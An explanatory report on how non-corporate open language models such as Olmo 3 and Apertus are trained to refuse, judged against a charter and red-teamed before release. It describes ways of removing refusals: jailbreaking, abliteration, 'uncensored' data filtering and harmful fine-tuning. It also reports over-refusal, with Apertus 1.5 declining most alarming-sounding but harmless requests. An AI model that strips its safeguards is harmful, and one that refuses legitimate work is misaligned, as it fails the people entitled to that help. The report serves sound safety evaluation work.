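# Safety practices in community-built and non-corporate open AI models

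## Who builds open models outside companies, and what they release

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies own the best-known models, and mostly run them on their own servers and sell access. Since 2020, other groups have also trained language models and put them online for anyone to download. These groups include volunteers who met on a chat server, non-profit institutes, universities, and consortia with time on a public supercomputer. Their models are called community-built, though "community" fits some of them loosely. Safety here mostly means that a model refuses to help with serious harm and does not produce abuse unprompted. The builder controls this behavior until release, after which anyone with a copy can change it.

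### How a language model is made, and where safety enters

People download a model as a file of parameters, or weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns text into a prediction. These numbers are set during training. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Ding and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of an open model into pretraining, post-training and reuse after release. Post-training usually consists of training on example answers and then on preferences, so there are usually three training steps before release.

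Pretraining comes first and costs by far the most. The builder collects a very large body of text, splits it into tokens (words or parts of words) and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training process adjusts the weights slightly to lower −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and much else from the text, which may include slurs, private details and instructions for doing dangerous things. Even a small model needs a lot of hardware. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, reports in *Introducing Olmicro* that training its 2.7-billion-parameter model took about a week on 16 machines with eight Nvidia processors each.

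Pretraining produces a base model, which mainly continues text. When given a question, it may answer or add more questions. Builders can use data filtering at this stage, removing chosen material from the training text so that the model never learns it.

Next, the builder writes or gathers requests paired with good answers and trains the base model on them the same way as before, usually scoring only its predictions of the answer's tokens. Refusal training begins here, because some of the requests are harmful and are paired with refusals. A careful builder also includes helpful answers to harmless requests that merely sound alarming, such as how to kill a stuck computer process, because a model trained on alarming words only alongside refusals tends to refuse too often. Researchers call this over-refusal.

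Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. The training raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, widens the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities relative to the gap in the model before this step. Builders address safety through their choice of which answers count as better. For example, they prefer a refusal to a recipe for poison, but also a plain answer to a needless refusal. Some builders add a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and an automatic score rewards the good ones. Ai2 used all of these steps for Olmo 3, its model family of late 2025. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes the sequence from pretraining to the finished assistant.

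Filtering training data affects what information a model learns, while training on example answers and preferences mostly affects how it uses that information. A model that refuses to explain a poison may well still have the explanation in its weights. Another common measure is a guard model, a separate classifier that checks requests and answers. Someone who runs the main model on a private machine can leave it out.

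### Open weights and full openness

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A fully open model also comes with its training code, its documentation, and either its training data or a recipe for assembling that data. Builders of both kinds have called their models "open source", so users can't tell from that phrase alone which kind a model is.

Mark Dingemanse (2024) showed how widely open models can differ in what their developers release by comparing BLOOMZ with Meta's Llama 3.1. His guide was written for the European Open Source AI Index, a public database that scores models on fourteen criteria of openness. BLOOMZ is the instruction-following version of BLOOM, a model by the research collaboration BigScience. People can download the weights of both models, though Meta asks them to fill in a consent form. BigScience also published the source code for training,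 fine-tuning and running its model, while Meta published only scripts for running Llama. BigScience described its pretraining text in detail and named the public collection of prompts it used for instruction tuning. Meta disclosed only that it had used a mix of publicly available data, and that it had used more than a million human comparisons for preference tuning, which it did not release.

Those comparisons matter for safety because they are the data used in the preference step. Without them, an outsider can test which requests Llama declines but cannot inspect the judgements used to train it to do so. Full openness removes that obstacle. But a fully open release also normally includes the base model, and often the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from between the stages, so anyone who wants a version without refusal training can download one instead of having to remove that training.

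Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source AI, asks for. The sixteen presumably exclude the Swiss model Apertus, because the report's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing weights, data and training code together. Most fully open models currently come from non-corporate builders.

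### The builders

EleutherAI is the oldest of the main projects. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started it in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat service, for people who wanted to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. By the end of that year the group had assembled the Pile, a public dataset of training text. It released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021, followed in early 2022 by GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model that was for a time the largest open-source language model in the world. EleutherAI became a non-profit in early 2023, funded by donations and grants. The NonProfit Times reported that this funding would let more than 20 contributors work full time. EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. In 2023 it also released Pythia, a family of base models in several sizes for research into how training works. Its current work includes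 safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

BigScience was far larger and did not last. Linåker and colleagues report that it had over 1,000 contributors from 66 nations and 250 organisations. Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing models, coordinated it, and the French government subsidised time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. In 2022 the project released BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that covers 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages.

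LAION, a German non-profit that relies on donations and public research grants, is better known for its image datasets. In its OpenAssistant project of 2022 and 2023, volunteers wrote conversations and rated one another's replies. The project trained assistants on this data, starting from existing models instead of pretraining its own. The index gives EleutherAI's Pythia-12B as the base model of the assistant it lists.

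Ai2 is a professional laboratory that Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, started in 2014. GeekWire, a Seattle news site, put its staff at roughly 200 in March 2026. Its OLMo models are fully open. Tülu is the name of both its post-training recipe and the models made with it, the largest of which starts from the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million for open models for science, including $77 million from Nvidia. Ai2 released the Olmo 3 family on 20 November 2025 and announced an update, Olmo 3.1, in *Olmo 3* three weeks later. The newest releases are small. Olmicro, released on 30 November 2026, consists of five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. DR Tulu 2 followed a day later, and Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes it as a fully open research agent of 4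 billion parameters.

The Swiss AI Initiative built Apertus and trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. The initiative's leading partners are two technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). EPFL's *Apertus* gives the sizes of the first release, in September 2025, as 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. CSCS (2026) lists image and audio input and better reasoning among the changes. At about the same time, CSCS released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 compact models. According to Interconnects (2026), a newsletter on open models, the team made the larger 1.5 model by training Apertus 1.0 on a further 2 trillion tokens. Version 2.0 is due in 2027.

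Several other public projects build open models. The August 2026 edition of the index includes EuroLLM-22B, from the European research project UTTER, and Salamandra-7B, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. In Japan, the National Institute of Informatics (NII) trains models within an open research community, LLM-jp. NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs* announced two of them in April 2026, trained on about 12 trillion tokens. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, call Stanford University's Marin project an "open lab" because the team publishes its experiments and failures along with its models. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how a small team trained a 32-billion-parameter base model in this way.

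The largest fully open release so far is K2 Horizon, which an institute at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, published on 3 September 2026. It comprises six models of 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, with weights, code, training data and methods. MBZUAI (2026) says it built the largest to compete with the leading open-weight models. Succeeding would be unusual for a fully open model. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss firm that uses Apertus, estimated in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at its launch. This gap matters when judging risk because a weaker model can do less harm when its refusals fail, but K2 Horizon is a reason not to assume the gap is permanent.

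### Where the border with companies blurs

Nearly all of these projects have some company involvement. EleutherAI trained its early models on computing time donated by Google, and later received money and hardware from cloud companies. Marin 32B was trained on Google's chips, and one of the two people who announced Marin in 2025 was a Google product manager. Hugging Face staff worked with academics in BigScience. Linåker and colleagues interviewed developers from fourteen open projects and identified five forms of organisation, one of which is the company-sponsored grassroots project.

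People also move between non-corporate groups and companies. Leahy and Black went on from EleutherAI to found the company Conjecture in 2022. Percy Liang, who created Marin, is also a co-founder of two companies, according to the notice for his conference talk *Marin* (Liang, 2026). Ai2 has seen the most movement. By May 2026 at least ten of its former staff had joined Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*. Money was part of the reason. Ai2's main funder, a foundation created on Allen's instructions, was moving from a yearly budget to grants for particular proposals, and GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* cites people with knowledge of the matter who expected it to favour applications over building open models. Nvidia has also agreed to buy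 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as Taha (2026) reported in September in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*.

Community-built models are therefore best identified by who leads the work, though some, such as Tülu, are still hard to classify. Ai2 chose the example answers and preferences used to fine-tune Tülu's largest version, but Meta had already chosen the underlying model's pretraining data, so Ai2 could not filter it. Staff losses also matter because the weights stay online after a team leaves, and whether anyone remains to correct a fault in them depends on the next grant.

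### What changes once the weights are public

A company that finds a dangerous fault in a model on its own servers can retrain the model, add a filter or close an account, and every user gets the change at once. A builder who has published a model's weights can upload a corrected version, ask people to switch and delete the original page, but cannot recall or disable the copies people have already downloaded. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that produced offensive text in the style of an internet forum, but the weights remained available elsewhere.

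Yannic Kilcher made GPT-4chan by training EleutherAI's GPT-J further on posts from the forum. Anyone who has a model's weights can do this without asking or telling the builder, and at a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining. In March 2023 a Stanford group turned the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models into an assistant, Alpaca, for about $600, with three hours of training. Builders do not know about all the reuse of their models, even when they welcome it. The Apertus team's community lead told Swissinfo that Apertus had four million downloads, at least 70 deployments and more than a hundred derivative versions, but the last two figures include only the cases he knew of.

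Judging whether a community-built model is safe means answering three questions, each of which needs its own evidence. One is whether the model behaves well as released. Testers can check this by sending it harmful and harmless requests and counting how often it refuses each kind. Base models have had no refusal training, so they have no refusal behaviour to measure in the usual sense.

Another question is whether a model still behaves safely after people modify it for harmless reasons. AI Singapore adapted Apertus to the languages of Southeast Asia, and researchers at EPFL used it as a foundation for medical models. Other developers compress models to run on cheaper machines. Further training and compression both change the weights that produce a model's refusals, so they can weaken those refusals unintentionally, and developers may not think to test for this.

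The remaining question is whether any safety property survives deliberate attempts to remove it, such as training the model to comply with every request or teaching it the material its builder filtered out. Researchers call a property's ability to withstand such training its tamper resistance. This resistance is a matter of degree because the attacker has the weights, unlimited attempts and no one watching, so it is useful to measure how much data, computing time and skill the attack takes.

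## Project reports: how the models are trained to refuse and to follow values

What a community-built model refuses at release depends mostly on its post-training, and builders have put very different amounts of work into that. Some published only base models. Others asked volunteers to write good answers, and the latest projects train on millions of examples, many of which other models wrote or scored. Most of these builders publish their training data, so readers can measure the share that concerns safety, which is small.

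### From no refusal training to hand-written answers

EleutherAI's Pythia and BigScience's BLOOM are base models without refusal training. BigScience made BLOOMZ by fine-tuning BLOOM on ordinary language tasks, such as summarising a text or answering a question about it, so the tuning did not teach the model which requests to decline. Anyone who offers such a model to the public has to add safeguards themselves.

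More than 13,500 volunteers wrote about 161,000 messages in 35 languages for LAION's OpenAssistant, playing both the user and the assistant. Within the project's guidelines, they decided case by case how an assistant should reply to an unpleasant request. Unlike in the larger training recipes that followed, people wrote and graded the answers.

Later developers still use these conversations, but sometimes replace the volunteers' replies. Ai2 included 7,132 OpenAssistant prompts in the training examples for Olmo 3 Instruct, the ordinary assistant in its Olmo 3 family. For Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, Ai2 kept the volunteers' questions and used DeepSeek R1, a Chinese company's model, to generate new replies.

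Around 2023, many open projects were removing refusals. Interconnects' *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap*, an essay apparently from that year, describes how builders deleted stock phrases such as "as a language model" from popular training sets and called the result "uncensored". Some of these models scored better on automatic tests of helpfulness. The essay leaves open who would pay to make a free model safe. Companies did safety work largely to protect their reputations, while most users of open models were then small firms building prototypes.

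Deleting refusals from the training data can also prepare a model for refusal training. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes safety experiments that first removed examples containing phrases such as "I apologize, but" from a general training mixture, so that the model would not learn self-contradictory refusals. About 300,000 examples remained. The same kind of keyword filter can help build an uncensored model or a safe one, depending on what the builder adds afterwards.

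Two smaller groups wrote their own safety examples. In 2024, an international team of volunteers and academics released Aurora-M, a multilingual model with 15 billion parameters. The team tuned it on about 5,000 instructions from red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model produce harmful output. People reviewed the examples, and the team chose subjects to match concerns in the October 2023 US executive order on AI, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In Japan, researchers connected with LLM-jp made AnswerCarefully, a set of about 1,800 questions that need careful handling, each with a reference answer. They took the risk categories from earlier English datasets but wrote the items by hand for Japanese circumstances.

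### Ai2's safety data

The Apertus team reused part of Ai2's safety data, which consists mainly of three datasets. One, CoCoNot, is used to train models to recognize when not to comply. Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) explains that this includes harmless cases, such as requests for information the model cannot provide. Another, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 training examples, which Ai2 made with a system that finds and reproduces the tricks people use to get around refusals.

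Ai2 assembled the remaining set, WildGuardMix, for training a guard model. According to *WildGuard* (2024), the training part has 86,759 items: 48,783 requests alone and 37,976 requests with answers. Some requests are direct and others are disguised, for example as a story or role-play, and both kinds include harmful and harmless requests. Without the harmless disguised requests, a model could learn to refuse every story or role-play.

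Ai2 combined CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak for Tülu 3 in 2024 and reused the prompts for Olmo 3. The example prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct include 10,957 from CoCoNot, 49,373 from WildGuardMix and 49,965 from WildJailbreak, together about 5% of 2.15 million. Safety prompts make up about 10% of the Instruct preference data, or 26,700 of 260,000. The 7-billion-parameter Think model had about 90,000 safety examples among 2.27 million, and the Think preference data had 11,900 among 200,000. Training for both Instruct and Think ends with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety set.

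To test whether safety data makes a model worse at other things, Ai2 added one category of data at a time to a base mixture of 100,000 examples. In the Instruct experiments, safety data lowered the average score from 29.0 to 27.0, the largest drop for any category. Most of the loss came from programming, where the score fell from 23.2 to 14.0. Data for following precise instructions lowered the programming score almost as much, so the loss is not specific to refusals. In the Think experiments, the average rose from 39.2 to 40.9 with safety data, mainly because of a better chat score. Neither set of results includes a safety score, so they don't show whether the data made the models safer. The Tülu 3 team had earlier found that leaving out the safety data lowered safety scores but changed other skills little.

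### How preference tuning turns a choice into training

Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 both use direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For one request and two answers, the loss that training tries to lower is

L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

Here x is the request, y₊ the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives the whole answer y, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. π₀(y|x) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that sets how much a given change in the ratios affects L. All logarithms are natural, and training averages L over all pairs.

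At the start, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and L is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes y₊ about 148 times as likely as before and y₋ about 1/148 as likely. The logarithms of the ratios are then about 5 and −5, the bracket equals about 10, and L falls to about 0.31. Because L depends only on the difference between the logarithms, it can also fall while both answers become less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The probability they lose goes to answers that nobody has rated.

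Ai2 had Qwen3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, write the preferred answers (y₊) and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B write the rejected ones (y₋). The reasoning is that a model learns more from a clear difference in quality between the two answers than from the quality of either one. Ai2 mostly did not choose answers by a content rule, such as using a refusal as y₊ and a recipe as y₋ for a dangerous request. For Instruct, it added pairs in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had picked the preferred answer and the worst one.

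For safety prompts, the method counts the larger Qwen model's answer as better whatever it contains, apart from filters for topic and for mentions of other models' identities. Olmo therefore learns to refuse when the larger model refuses and the smaller one complies, and to comply when the reverse happens. Ai2 chose which harms the prompts cover, but for these pairs, which requests Olmo learns to refuse depends largely on how Alibaba trained the Qwen models.

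### Apertus 1.0 and its charter

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a post-training recipe that the Apertus team built around written rules called the Swiss AI Charter. Post-training began with roughly four million example answers, including 10,793 from CoCoNot, 46,808 chat and safety examples from an Nvidia collection, and 226 questions and answers about the charter.

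The team excluded data with non-commercial, share-alike or unclear licences. On Tülu 3's data, with test questions already removed, this filter lowered the average score over 13 benchmarks by 5.8%, and scores on tests of toxicity and social bias also fell. Builders that want safety data without these licence problems therefore have less to choose from.

The charter has 11 articles and 68 clauses. Several articles state aims common to most assistants: accurate answers, sound reasoning, courtesy, and honesty about being a machine. Article 4 requires the model to refuse harmful requests "even if they sound legitimate". Others are more distinctively Swiss, such as article 7, which favours consensus over winner-take-all outcomes and local solutions over central ones. Article 10 keeps control with humans and rules out self-preservation and power-seeking. The approach follows Anthropic's constitutional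 AI, in which a model applies written principles to answers so that people need not rate each one.

The team also asked Swiss residents what they thought of the charter. It recruited 163 people through Prolific, an online panel, and through a laboratory at ETH Zurich, and about 88% passed an attention check. Respondents read the articles in full and rated whether chatbots should follow them, on a five-point scale from definite yes to definite no. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report average agreement of 97.3%, excluding neutral answers, but the eleven agreement rates they publish average 96.4%. With neutral answers counted, about 91% said yes. The stated sample size is also inconsistent with the results, because some entries are 0.5%, which would require at least 182 respondents. These discrepancies do not change the broad finding that most respondents supported the charter.

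The number of respondents is a minor weakness. With about 143 valid answers, a figure in the high nineties could be off by about three points by chance. Recruitment matters more, since people who take paid surveys or sign up at a university laboratory may differ from the rest of the country. Even a perfect sample of Swiss residents would not have fixed the questions, which were very general. Few people will say that a chatbot should be inaccurate or should not prevent harm. Respondents gave a single answer to each article, which could have up to nine clauses, and in this part of the survey they never had to weigh one article against another.

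In a second task, respondents ranked the articles. Knowledge and reasoning standards came clearly first, preventing harm and human agency ranked high, and resolving conflicts between values ranked near the bottom. The article on resolving conflicts would matter most in hard cases, such as when an adult asks about drug doses and respect for autonomy conflicts with caution. The survey offered no rival charter and had no respondents from other countries, so it cannot support the claim that these values are distinctively Swiss. It supports only the weaker claim that hardly anyone in the sample objected to them. A more informative test would be to show people two answers to a difficult request and check whether they prefer the one that training rewarded.

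### Who applies the charter

A model has to turn the articles into scores. The team first had Qwen3-32B sort the preference prompts into ordinary ones and controversial ones, whose answers depend on a person's ideology. The final collection had 380,537 ordinary prompts and 72,698 controversial ones, some of which came from two other datasets. The sorting matched 73% of 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities. People also found the task hard and were unanimous on only 52% of the items. Some plainly harmful requests counted as controversial, such as one to flood forums with false claims about vaccines.

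Only the controversial prompts went to the charter judge, Qwen3-32B. It received the full charter, the request and an answer, and was told to reply with only a rating from 1 to 9. The team averaged the nine possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, and then had the judge compare the five best answers in pairs. For ordinary prompts, a reward model scored each answer for quality without using the charter. The company Skywork had made this reward model by training a Llama model on 26 million preference pairs.

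To test the judge, the team had Qwen3-32B make good answers worse step by step and checked whether the judge's scores fell with each step. The instructions for spoiling an answer listed wrong facts, contradictions, missing parts, poor structure and typing errors, but nothing about values. The test therefore measures whether the judge can recognise a bad answer, and the judge was grading faults that the same model had introduced. A well-written answer that takes sides in a referendum would have been a better test of the charter.

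The recommended system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, also includes a summary of the charter. Anyone who runs the model with other instructions leaves out this summary.

### The QRPO loss, with an example

For version 1.0 the team trained on these scores with quantile reward policy optimisation, or QRPO. DPO uses only which of two answers is better, while QRPO uses how good each answer is compared with what the model already produces. For one request and one answer the loss is

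L = ( R − β · log Z − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) )²

with Z = β · (e^(1/β) − 1). The symbols x, y, π and π₀ mean the same as before. R is the quantile reward: the team sampled ten answers from the model as it stood before this stage, and R is the share of them that score no higher than y. An answer that beats all ten has R = 1. The constant β now sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour, and a small β allows larger changes. Again, training averages L over the data.

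Z keeps the target probabilities adding up to one. It is the average of e^(R/β) over all the answers the old model might give, which would be very hard to calculate with raw scores. Percentile ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 by construction, so the formula for Z gives this average exactly.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues set β to 5 and divided it by the number of tokens in the answer, which gave about 0.03 on average, so a typical answer had around 170 tokens. With 0.03 in place of β, log Z is about 29.83 and the normalising term β · log Z is about 0.895. The loss is zero when

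log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) = (R − 0.895) / 0.03

For an answer that beats all ten references, the right-hand side is about 3.5, so training pushes the answer's probability towards e^3.5, or about 33, times its old value. Spread over 170 tokens, this makes each token about 2% more likely. For an answer at the 70th percentile, the right-hand side is −6.5, so the target is about 1/660 of the old probability, even though the answer is better than most of what the model writes. The target is higher than the old probability only above the 89.5th percentile. With ten references, only ranks of 0.9 and 1 are above that point, and the target at 0.9 is just 1.2 times the old probability.

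For ordinary prompts, the team picked one answer that scored above all ten of Apertus's own and another that scored below their 20th percentile. The better answer therefore came from one of five other models, drawn from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. The 33-fold target thus applied to text from these models that Skywork's reward model scored above Apertus's own.

The team compared QRPO with DPO and found them about equal on the 8-billion-parameter model, with QRPO ahead on the 70-billion one.

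### What changed in Apertus 1.5

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports a different recipe for version 1.5. The text part of the example answers has 3.7 million samples, of which about 16,000 (0.4%) are refusal-style safety data. The team had found needless refusals and occasional harmful answers to dangerous requests in the Nvidia safety set, so it used GPT-OSS-120B-Safeguard, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to write new answers and a large Qwen model to check them. The next stage was reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, with no safety category. Most of the safety training came in later stages.

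For DPO, the next stage, the team kept the prompts from Ai2's Olmo 3 preference data but discarded the answers. Twenty-four models of very different sizes wrote new answers for a fixed set of 245,898 pairs, and a large Qwen judge scored them for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. Only the 70-billion-parameter model was trained on these pairs. Both models then went through online DPO, in which the model being trained writes several answers to each prompt and a judge picks the best and the worst. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored only helpfulness.

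Neither form of DPO scored responses for harmlessness, but the refusal rate for alarming but mostly harmless requests rose from a few percent to well over half during alignment, with most of the increase at this stage. Xu and colleagues do not explain the rise. A likely reason is that the Qwen judges count a refusal as the helpful answer to anything that sounds dangerous. If so, Apertus learned to refuse these requests from the judges, without a written rule.

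The team used the charter in the last stage of training, through a method called self-distillation policy optimisation. The model answers a request, and Qwen3.6-27B reads the answer and the charter and comments on how the answer could follow the charter more closely. The team then adds these comments to the request and calculates the probability that the same model now assigns to each token of its original answer. Training moves the model towards these probabilities when it is given only the original request, so that it behaves as if it had already received the comments. The stage used 8,354 safety prompts and took two hours on 32 nodes of the supercomputer.

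The team released only the 8-billion-parameter model with this stage applied, because the stage damaged the larger model's mathematical ability. They later traced the damage to mismatched tokenization settings. With the settings corrected, the stage raised the larger model's charter alignment by 2.4%. The earlier DPO stage, which did not use the charter, had raised it by 21.3 points. Charter alignment scores probably depend largely on how good a judge finds the answers overall, which fits with how general the charter's articles are.

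### What the builders depend on, and what they gain

Ai2 and the Apertus team wrote or chose their own prompts and published them, but they left much of the judging to companies' models. DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba models wrote answers for Olmo 3, and Qwen and GPT-4.1 judged them. In Apertus 1.0, Qwen sorted the prompts and applied the charter, and Skywork's model scored the rest. Apertus 1.5 used a wider range of models for answers and Qwen for nearly all its alignment scores.

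A project's rules can therefore be independent even if its application of them is not. Where a rule is vague, the judge's own training determines how the judge applies it, and the judge's makers have not published what that training contained. When preparing its example answers, Ai2 guarded against one such risk by removing reasoning traces that reflected Chinese political values. Filters like this can catch opinions that a teacher model states, but they are much less likely to catch subjects it avoids or kinds of requests it has learned to treat as dangerous.

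The Apertus team could have relied less on Qwen. When the model criticised its own answers in the charter stage, its answers won 73.2% of comparisons on charter alignment, against 67.4% with Qwen as judge. The team chose Qwen because self-criticism lowered mathematics performance by about 3%, according to Xu and colleagues. Even with self-criticism, Qwen would have had some influence, because the model had just gone through DPO with Qwen as judge.

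Machine judging helps builders score answers in large numbers. The controversial prompts in Apertus 1.0 required scores for more than 700,000 answers from Apertus alone, whereas OpenAssistant's thousands of volunteers produced about 460,000 ratings in all. Machine judging also spares people some unpleasant reading, a burden that Interconnects criticised company red teaming for shifting onto lower-paid workers.

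The kind of company model a builder uses as a judge also affects whether others can repeat its judgements. Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek R1 have downloadable weights, so an outsider with enough hardware can run the same judge on the same answers. GPT-4.1 runs only on servers that OpenAI controls or licenses, so repeating the judgements Ai2 made with it depends on continued access. Using an open-weight judge and publishing its instructions is a reasonable compromise for a small public project, but users cannot tell from the published charter alone what the model has learned to refuse.

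The recipes differ as follows. Amounts refer to safety data where the builders list it separately.

| Model or dataset | Data source | Amount | Method | Languages | Who wrote the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, BLOOM | None for refusals | None | Pretraining only | Pythia mainly English; BLOOM 46 | No refusal rules |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers' conversations | About 161,000 messages, not only safety | Example answers and ratings | 35 | Project guidelines and volunteers |
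| Aurora-M | Red-team instructions that people reviewed | About 5,000 | Example answers | Model covers English, Finnish, Hindi, Japanese, Vietnamese | The team, guided by a US executive order |
| AnswerCarefully | Hand-written questions and answers | About 1,800 | Example answers | Japanese | Japanese researchers, using earlier risk categories |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | CoCoNot, WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak | 110,000 examples; 26,700 preference prompts | Example answers, DPO | English | Ai2 for the prompts; Qwen and GPT-4.1 for many choices |
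| Olmo 3 Think (7B) | Same prompts, answers from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen | 90,000 examples; 11,900 preference prompts | Example answers, DPO | English | Ai2 for the prompts; the teacher models for many choices |
| Apertus 1.0 | CoCoNot, Nvidia data, charter questions, controversial prompts | 57,800 examples, including ordinary chat; 72,698 controversial prompts | Example answers, QRPO | 149 in post-training overall | The Apertus team's charter; Qwen applied it |
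| Apertus 1.5 | Nvidia prompts with new answers, Ai2 preference prompts, Gretel safety prompts | 16,000 examples; 8,354 charter prompts (8B only) | Example answers, DPO, self-distillation (8B only) | Multilingual overall; no separate figure for safety data | The same charter for the 8B; Qwen's judgement for both sizes |

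## Project records and interviews: red teaming and the decision to release

After a builder trains a model to refuse, someone has to check how well it does so and decide whether to publish it. Open weights cannot be recalled once published. Community projects have approached this decision in very different ways. The Apertus team now tests each candidate by hand and can hold it back. Ai2 invited hackers to attack a model it had already published. EleutherAI released its early models largely because it believed others would build such models anyway.

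### How the Apertus team tests its models

For Apertus 1.0, team members tested both assistants by hand for five risks: help with weapons of mass harm, military tactics, medical misinformation, false claims about private people, and disinformation in languages with few speakers online. For the weapons and tactics tests, Hernández-Cano and colleagues first jailbroke the model to get around its refusals, reasoning that anyone could do the same to published weights.

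The weapons test had two parts. In the first, testers asked for instructions that someone could follow at home. The model named some worrying ingredients, but its instructions were too incomplete to be more useful than sources a person could find quickly. In the second, testers described procedures that experts know to be dangerous and asked the model what would happen. It gave general safety warnings but did not identify any of the procedures as a way to make a weapon, so it would have been little help to someone choosing between methods.

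The team found nothing that it thought justified delaying the release. It treated resistance to jailbreaks as out of scope, because operators can add their own filters and attackers can remove the model's refusals anyway. It published some of its test questions, such as why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk, and opened a public repository where users could report failures. Users often reported that the model's text broke down in long conversations, especially ones that switched language. The benchmarks had not measured this, so the team added an automatic check for repetitive text to its tests for version 1.5.

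For version 1.5, the team made manual testing a condition of release. Xu and colleagues explain that a benchmark gives an average, while a single likely and severe risk should be enough to stop a release. Testers try every release candidate in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. The safety and security lead then recommends for or against release, and the recommendation and the full test report inform the decision. The lead's role is therefore advisory, so a poor test result does not by itself block a release.

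For each candidate, the team also makes a copy that does not refuse requests, using abliteration, a method that finds and suppresses the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals. If the ordinary model declines to explain a weapon, refusal training worked on that request. If the copy also fails to explain it, the model probably lacks the knowledge, which is more important because someone who wants to misuse the model can make the same copy. Testers also question the ordinary model over several conversations, posing as a malicious user who pretends to have an innocent interest.

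Testing a copy without refusals still gives only a lower limit on what a misuser could achieve, because someone with the weights could add to the model's knowledge by training it further on specialist texts or connecting it to a search engine. The tests that Xu and colleagues describe do not cover either method.

Three outside organisations had early access to the candidates. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, tested whether the models could help with hacking. Spiez Lab, the Swiss federal laboratory for protection against weapons of mass destruction, had access for weapons-related testing. The defence department's Cyber-Defence Campus looked at the overall risk.

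| Risk area | What testers found in Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|
| Chemical, radiological and similar weapons | Copies without refusals wrote realistic-looking recipes, but none was sufficient for home assembly or went beyond what is on the web |
| Military and dual-use knowledge | Nothing useful, with or without refusals |
| Covert influence campaigns | Free online detectors recognised the model's texts in several less common languages |
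| Help with sexual abuse, including of children | Much less compliance than Apertus 1.0 and about the same as similar open-weight models |
| Hacking | Limited usefulness, well below other common open-weight models |
| Instructions hidden in images | The candidates did not follow them |
| Known false political stories | Very little repetition |
| Harmful health advice | Consistent warnings, except in Serbian |
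| False claims about private people | Almost always rejected an invented lawsuit, except in Serbian |

### How much the Apertus results show

The weapons result covers less than the category's name suggests. Xu and colleagues assumed a moderately skilled attacker working at home, so they left out biological weapons, which require special equipment, and nuclear weapons, which require materials that are very hard to get. This is a fair assumption for a medium-sized model, but the result provides little evidence about how much the model could help a trained biologist with a laboratory.

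The influence test is weaker. The testers were reassured that free detectors could recognise the model's texts, but people reading social media posts seldom run them through a detector. A better test would show the posts to native speakers and ask which ones a person wrote. The team had some evidence of this kind for version 1.0, when it noticed that texts in the rarest languages and dialects contained enough mistakes for a human reader to spot.

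Serbian was the only test language that the team considered low-resource, meaning that little training text exists for it. In Serbian, the model refused weapons requests less often and handled health advice and invented lawsuits worse. Hernández-Cano and colleagues had already seen medical answers deteriorate in such languages in version 1.0 and had called for more systematic testing. The weakness remained in the next version and again did not stop the release. Apertus's pretraining text covers more than a thousand languages, so results from the other four test languages, all widely used in Europe, probably overstate how well the model behaves in the rest.

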